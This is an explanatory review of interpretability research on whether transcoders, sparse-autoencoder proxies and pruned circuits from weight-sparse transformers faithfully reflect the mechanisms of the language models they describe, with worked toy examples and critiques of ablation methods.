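In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) looked for the simplest case in which a transcoder uses a different mechanism from the layer it reproduces. He notes that a single-layer transcoder has limited room to do this because it must reproduce the layer's output in one step, just as two sorting programs whose memory must match after every step are probably the same program. His example shows that the mechanism can still differ within a single step.

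The true layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most coordinates are zero and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the two units per coordinate in the formula. Olah uses a tanh penalty because plain L1 gave duplicate latents. He then replaces a fraction of the data with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a latent that responds to p and outputs p. This latent is unfaithful because the true layer processes p the same way as any other input.

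The sparsity penalty explains why it appears. The table compares two ways to output p, with the L1 penalty computed as each latent's value times the length of its decoder vector.

| Latents used for p | Active latents | L1 penalty | tanh penalty, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each coordinate | 3 | 3 | 2.89 |
| One for the whole point | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Both ways reconstruct p perfectly. The reduction in the penalty applies each time p occurs, and Olah finds that the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength determines whether such latents form.

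For example, let the new latent be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 at p, with p as its decoder vector. The latents for single coordinates must now stay off at p, so let the one for x₁ be ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and likewise for the other two. The latents for negative values stay the same. This transcoder gives the right output at p, and also when one of the three coordinates is positive and the other two are zero. But at (1, 1, 0) it outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), and at (−1, 0, 0) it outputs (1, 0.6, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0). Training will therefore favour a latent like this only if p is common enough for the lower sparsity penalty there to outweigh the errors elsewhere.

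The Jacobian at p shows that the mechanism is different even where the output is right. For the first three coordinates, the rows are

true layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Lowering x₁ by 0.1 lowers only y₁ in the true layer, but it lowers all three outputs of the transcoder. The six off-diagonal entries are dependencies that the layer does not have.

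### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

summed over all entries. He prefers this to comparing weights because reordering or rescaling a layer's units changes its weights but not its Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active unit, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights.

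Computing both Jacobians in full would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies them by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², which on average equals the full penalty up to a constant. In the example, the difference between the Jacobians has six entries of size 1, so the full penalty is 6. Suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If all three entries of v have the same sign, which happens in a quarter of cases, the estimate is 12. Otherwise it is 4. The average is ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 4 = 6.

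Adding this term removed the latent for p in Olah's experiment, although the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also satisfy the term without changing its mechanism. For example, it can add a latent ReLU(x₂ − 0.99) that subtracts its value from y₁ and y₃. At p the latent's value is only 0.01, but its slope is 1, so it cancels two of the false entries in the Jacobian. Three such latents cancel all six. The L1 penalty rises only from 1.73 to 1.77, still far below the 3 for the faithful solution, and the outputs at p are off by just 0.02. But the number of active latents rises from 1 to 4, so a penalty that counted them would be lower for the faithful solution. Consistent with this, Olah finds that the tanh penalty helps. He also suggests penalising the size of each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which here would come to 7.2 for the transcoder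 with the extra latents and 3 for the faithful one.

Even a transcoder that uses the same mechanism as the model perhaps shouldn't match its Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the Jacobian will contain one large effect for that concept and nine small ones caused by the shared neurons. Olah thinks the small effects aren't worth reproducing.

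He describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of a colleague's talk at a lab meeting. The remedy has worked in one setting, with a known layer and one repeated point. That setting is also easy because the true Jacobian is diagonal.

Measurements suggest that real transcoders can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the Jacobians of six published transcoders for Gemma 3 models with those of the original layers. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the original Jacobians is 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a baseline that keeps only some of the layer's own neurons. Most of the transcoders' similarity comes from latents that closely resemble single neurons. The remaining latents, which are the reason for training a transcoder, contribute only about 0.1 to the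 cosine similarity in most layers.

### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah's argument about matching memory after every step applies less well to a cross-layer transcoder. Its early latents can write directly to later MLPs, so it can produce the output of the second step without using the result of the first. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a network that computes

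(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If c and d also differ, the sum is 2 and i = 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i = 0. Each of the nine variables has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

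A cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly, but no latent in the second layer was ever active. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and output both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detected inputs for which one of the XORs is false. A graph from this transcoder has edges from the inputs to i but none from e, f, g or h to i.

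In the network itself, those are the only edges into i, and cutting them breaks the computation. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, and the second-layer latents took input only from e, f, g and h, as they should.

The researchers attribute the different mechanism to the sparsity penalty. Once a latent is active, adding decoder vectors for further layers increases the penalty only a little. If a latent has two decoder vectors of length 1, their joint length is 1.41, whereas two separate latents would have a total length of 2. For N layers, the joint length is √N, and the total for separate latents is N. Under a top-k rule, extra decoder vectors aren't penalized at all.

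The toy model is imperfect evidence for this explanation. Averaged over the 16 inputs, the original network has 1.25 active units and the transcoder has about two active latents, so the transcoder's lookup table is less sparse than the original network. This is possibly because the researchers standardised the activations before training, which turns zeros into non-zero values that some latent may then have to supply. The example shows that a perfect cross-layer reconstruction can skip a step, but the claim that the penalty favours skipping depends more on the sparsity argument and on evidence from real models.

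### Evidence from real models and its critics

If the argument about the sparsity penalty is right, cross-layer transcoders should do too much of their computation in early layers. The researchers trained one on GPT-2, along with a set of single-layer transcoders. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the single-layer transcoders, the number of active latents was similar across layers.

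They then built attribution graphs for 60 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, using Hanna and Piotrowski's cross-layer transcoder and single-layer transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Nearly all of the cross-layer latents' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while that of the single-layer latents was spread about evenly across layers. This comparison is less controlled because different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder.

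Early concentration is not necessarily an error, because a model may amplify the same concept in layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder is meant to merge these repetitions. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long with their cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones, and count this as an advantage. But merging may also hide interactions between concepts. In their example, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer graph doesn't show that after latents for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, the two concepts reinforce each other through several layers.

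One suggested way to tell repetition from a real intermediate step is to cut the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should persist if later layers only repeat the concept, and fail if a later layer needs the earlier result. This test is easy in the Boolean network, where every variable has its own direction, but harder in a language model.

Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The single-layer graph contains latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and these combine with latents for words related to selling. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb latents, which makes it look as if the model had only memorised the text. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them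 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised.

The steering results are good evidence that Gemma uses something like these verb latents, but not that the rest of the single-layer graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that the model might actually look up the licence text, in which case the single-layer transcoders would be adding intermediate steps that the model doesn't use.

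One reader of an early write-up asked for inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, on which the cross-layer version of the Boolean network gives wrong outputs, because he thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but replied that two different mechanisms can agree on every input, just as repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same product. They are right about what faithfulness means, but the test would still show whether the skipped step has practical consequences. Another reader pointed out that a single layer is enough to compute this function and asked whether the difference matters. This reader also found the licence example unconvincing, since the transcoder could simply have missed a latent in that one case. The researchers answered that a transcoder is meant to show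 how the model solved the task, which a perfect reconstruction alone does not do.

As a remedy, the researchers had proposed adding up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to N layers with vectors of length 1 gives a total of N instead of √N. A reader commented that they had tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may explain this. With c = 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty on a single latent is tanh(1.41) = 0.89 under the usual rule and tanh(2) = 0.96 under the proposed one. Two separate latents, each writing to one layer, have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, so one latent that writes to both layers still has a much smaller penalty.

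### Certifying a sparse proxy

Without a known circuit to compare against, researchers often measure how well a sparse model reproduces activations or outputs, but these tests can disagree. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse transcoders that make a base model imitate a reasoning model. One test replaces only some of the reasoning model's layers with their imitations. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the activation error stayed low but the outputs of these mixed models became much worse, so layers with similar activations were not interchangeable.

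Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a formal certificate for sparse autoencoders. They replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and call the result a proxy. They also restrict the proxy to latents that were active on a separate calibration dataset. Then

loss of the original ≤ loss of the restricted proxy + average gap + Δη

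The gap is the difference in loss between the original and the unrestricted proxy, η is the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the calibration set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The certificate estimates these terms on new data and adds a margin for sampling error. The certificate counts as informative if the total is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

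For Llama-3-8B, uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits per token. The table shows the three terms and their sum without the sampling margin.

| Layer | Proxy loss | Gap | Δη | Sum | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67% |

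No amount of data can make the certificate informative at the four layers tested up to layer 16, but it can become informative at the four tested from layer 20 on. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal find that reconstructions are better in late layers, which also amplify the remaining errors less, though the layer made much less difference in GPT-2. They apply their own top-k rule to every autoencoder, whether or not it was trained with one, so the very poor results in early layers may be partly due to the test.

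The standard for an informative certificate is also low. The certificate is informative even at layer 20, where the proxy disagrees with the original about the most likely token nearly two-thirds of the time, so it is more useful for rejecting a bad autoencoder than for approving a good one.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their notion of faithfulness covers predictions, not causes or meanings. A similar certificate for transcoders would accept the Boolean lookup table, because its reconstruction is perfect on every possible input, which makes the gap zero.

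## Weight-sparse transformers and the circuits pruned from them

Transcoders can skip steps in a model's computation because they are separate networks fitted after the model is trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they train language models with nearly all weights held at zero, then prune away everything a given task doesn't need. The zero weights are part of the model itself, but the pruning has its own faithfulness problems.

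### Training with a fixed number of weights

The models use the GPT-2 architecture, usually with eight layers, and are trained on Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training starts with all the weights and reduces the number kept over the first half of the run. A zeroed weight still gets gradient updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update is large enough.

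Gao and colleagues set a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights (the L0 count) instead of penalizing it. They also tried an L0 penalty with random gates, which gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity. They limit the activations too, keeping about a quarter of them at each point.

A network with few weights can still have many dependencies, as the hub network does. But in a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron reads only a few channels (entries) of the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many channels.

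For a model of a given size, fewer non-zero weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider improves this trade-off. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models with similar ability, and Barez and colleagues say that models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights are still hard to keep interpretable.

### Pruning with mean ablation

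Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quote to close a string. A node in their circuits is a neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value), or a read from or write to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

Pruning keeps the weights fixed. For each node, it learns an on/off mask that is the same for every token and prompt, minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The final circuit is the smallest one found with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

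Pruning fixes each deleted node at its average value over the training text. This is called mean ablation, and the main alternative, zero ablation, sets the node to zero. Suppose a node's value h always lies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, and the next unit computes 10 − h. Mean ablation makes that unit output 5, a normal value, while zero ablation makes it output 10, which it never does in the full model. Mean ablation removes the node's information about a particular prompt but leaves its constant contribution, which the circuit still receives even though the node is no longer counted as part of it.

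Another option is to swap in activations from a paired prompt. Gao and colleagues found that this gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. For example, if both prompts use the same variable name, the swap can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works as follows:

1. At the opening quote, the first MLP computes two values. One neuron detects a quote of either type. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
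2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so the final token attends mostly to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the value for the quote type to the final token, where it raises the probability of the matching quote.

This circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and its attention channels to the rest of the network, so the same neurons and channels may have other functions on other text. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes keep their meaning across all the training text.

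The circuit for nested lists has stronger support because it predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold to choose between one closing bracket and two. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The model should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

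These examples are favourable because the team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, deleting leftover nodes by hand. In the bracket circuit, they also merged some redundant parts and rescaled two nodes to compensate.

### Circuit size and necessity

Averaged over the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with a similar training loss. This held at every task loss tested.

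The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. Counting nodes would be a fairer comparison. Pruning deletes nodes, and in a dense model every weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, whereas a sparse model with two weights per node has 20. So part of the reduction in edges follows from the training constraint, as it did for the attention edges in Draye and colleagues' models.

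Gao and colleagues also deleted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the reverse of pruning. The task loss became much worse, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. This test rules out circuits that have nothing to do with the task, but it can't show that the nodes work the same way inside the full model as they do alone.

### Bridges to a dense model

A new sparse model doesn't explain an existing dense one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues keep the dense model fixed and train the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse activations and a decoder back, so it resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

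Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards mixed models, which start in one network and switch to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions. A four-layer model has eight steps that either network could compute, which makes 256 combinations, but training covers only those that switch once.

They tested the bridges by steering: they changed a channel for quote type in the sparse model from its double-quote value to its single-quote value, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. On another task, a similar edit that made a line look as if it should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

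This shows that the dense model responds to a direction for quote type. It doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses that direction through the same steps as the sparse model. Showing that would require comparing interventions along the whole circuit. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### A replication and a nonsense task

An independent replication trained sparse transformers and a dense one on simple stories, and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. Two of its tasks required choosing the right pronoun, and the third required choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The main result mostly held up, and the circuits again looked interpretable.

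Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, so the researcher used it for the remaining experiments. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the circuit would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

One test used a nonsense task. The original task was to continue "when Rita …" with a matching pronoun later in the sentence. In the altered version, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A sensible model of English wouldn't do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference in size is some reassurance, but since pruning can find a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds for real behaviour can't be trusted.

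The cancelling network from the background section shows how this can happen. It computes h₁ = ReLU(2x), h₂ = ReLU(x) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, so y is always zero. If pruning deletes h₂, the output becomes 2x for positive x, so the pruned network's output depends on x although the full network's does not. A large model has many such combinations, and pruning searches for the ones that lower the task loss.

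This weakens an argument in the original paper. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation can push a model into unnatural states, but they expect this to hurt performance far more often than it helps. That is reasonable for an arbitrary ablation, but less so for the ablations used in pruning, which are selected because they help performance.

The replication also found that circuits for real tasks can work differently from the model. In the full model, one attention head finds the name by attending to it from the last token. The pruned circuit loses this step because it has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. For example, if the value is 5 at the name and 0 at four other tokens, the average is 1, which is enough to carry the gender.

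Pruning changes what some nodes represent. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning. Labels for such nodes based on the pruned model's activations therefore describe something the full model doesn't contain.

### A circuit that fails where the model succeeds

The clearest consequence appeared in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the gender of the first person or pick the opposite of the second person's, and either rule would give the right answer. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender.

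The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't rely mainly on the opposite of the second name's gender. The researcher ran pruning from 100 different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts. Adding such prompts to the pruning data would expose this particular error, but a researcher would have to suspect the error already to know to add them.

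Layer normalisation can also let a pruned circuit perform well for reasons that don't hold in the full model. This step divides the activation vector by a measure of its size before the model makes its prediction. Suppose ten nodes in the full model together contribute 10 in the direction of the correct word, and the whole vector has length 100. After division by the length, their contribution is 0.1. A pruned circuit with one of those nodes contributes only 1, but if the vector's length has dropped to 2, the result is 0.5, five times the effect of all ten nodes in the full model.

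Keeping the divisor at its original value prevents this, since the single node would then contribute 0.01. When the researcher kept it fixed, the circuits were much larger for the same loss. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation is only part of the problem.

The researcher's conclusion is only about the pruning method. Sparse training may still produce models that are easier to understand. It is not known whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense ones if the pruning had to be faithful.

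### Testing many combinations of ablations

A proposed remedy is to switch the supposedly irrelevant nodes on and off in different combinations during pruning, instead of deleting them all at once. If they really are irrelevant, the output should stay the same for every combination. In the cancelling network, a circuit that contains only h₁ outputs 2x with h₂ off and zero with h₂ on, so switching h₂ at random would expose the problem. A large circuit has too many combinations to try them all, but one can sample them at random or train an adversary to find the most damaging ones. The adversary needs restrictions, such as using the same combination for a whole batch of prompts, or it could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit.

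Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this test into a method for dense models. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing another. They train the pieces so that only a few matter on any input. The output must stay close to the original even when an adversary partly or fully removes the other pieces in the worst combination it can find. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and report a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than with transcoders.

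This is a stricter standard than mean ablation because it requires the important pieces to work with the rest present. The adversary's search is imperfect, so a circuit that passes could still fail on a combination the search missed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits that pass the usual tests need not be unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for two circuits that choose the right name in sentences about two people, with a penalty for shared edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both.

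Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports many valid mechanisms for one task, but their results allow another explanation. When they removed the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is zero-ablated, in which case it would fail the test with many combinations.

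Circuits with different edges can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five Pythia models, using common and rare words. The edges differed, but circuits found with one kind of word worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Keeping every outgoing edge of a selected node, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

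Conclusions about circuits also depend on how the circuits are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in formal proofs. Between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, the overlap in the ten most important attention heads was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had equal scores, and the comparison had ranked tied heads in a fixed order. Breaking the ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

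*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) still finds circuits more stable across reasonable choices of method than random circuits of the same size, so they are not meaningless. But passing a necessity test doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components pass such tests, yet removing them harms performance on other tasks as much as on their own.

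### Explaining single weights

Studying each weight in the full model is one way to avoid the problems of pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero, find the tokens where predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe those tokens with a short rule, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

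To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the restoration recovers 90% of the effect. They then restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passes if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the effect, the second recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

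The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that pass. The strictest test requires reliable success across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

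The comparison between the two replication models is the most useful because they have the same architecture. It supports sparse training without depending on the faulty pruning method. The exact percentages are less reliable, since they changed by up to 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights fail the strict test. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the rules only list tokens, and none tracks a state such as being inside a string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore can't use these rules to confirm the steps of the string circuit.

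### Making a dense model sparse afterwards

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix W in an existing dense model with a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. If the column is (1, 0, 3) and the row is (0, 2), the unit computes x₁ + 3x₃ and adds twice that sum to the second output. They fit A and B to reproduce the layer's outputs on a small amount of text, with a limit on the number of non-zero entries.

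They rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, then run two tests on new prompts, one keeping only the top units and the other removing only those units. With one matrix replaced in GPT-2 or in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, these circuits needed fewer edges than circuits of transcoder latents. Much of this difference comes from the design of transcoders, whose latents normally have a weight for every input and output. In GPT-2, the circuits still needed fewer edges than the transcoder circuits when zero ablation was used instead of mean ablation.

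Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder. The loss was 3.90, and retraining the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. This is about the same as the 3.45 of a model that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, following Gao and colleagues' approach. Their own method needed less than 1% as much text as training from scratch, not counting GPT-2's original training text. But because of the retraining, these circuits, like Draye and colleagues', are only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

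In their tests of the model trained from scratch, on two of four tasks, removing the supposed circuit hardly reduced performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary for those tasks. This is not a direct test of Gao and colleagues' circuits, because only about 68% of the weights were zero, the activations were not sparse, and the units were chosen by ranking instead of learned masks. The model may also have been poor at those two tasks to begin with, which would leave little performance to lose.
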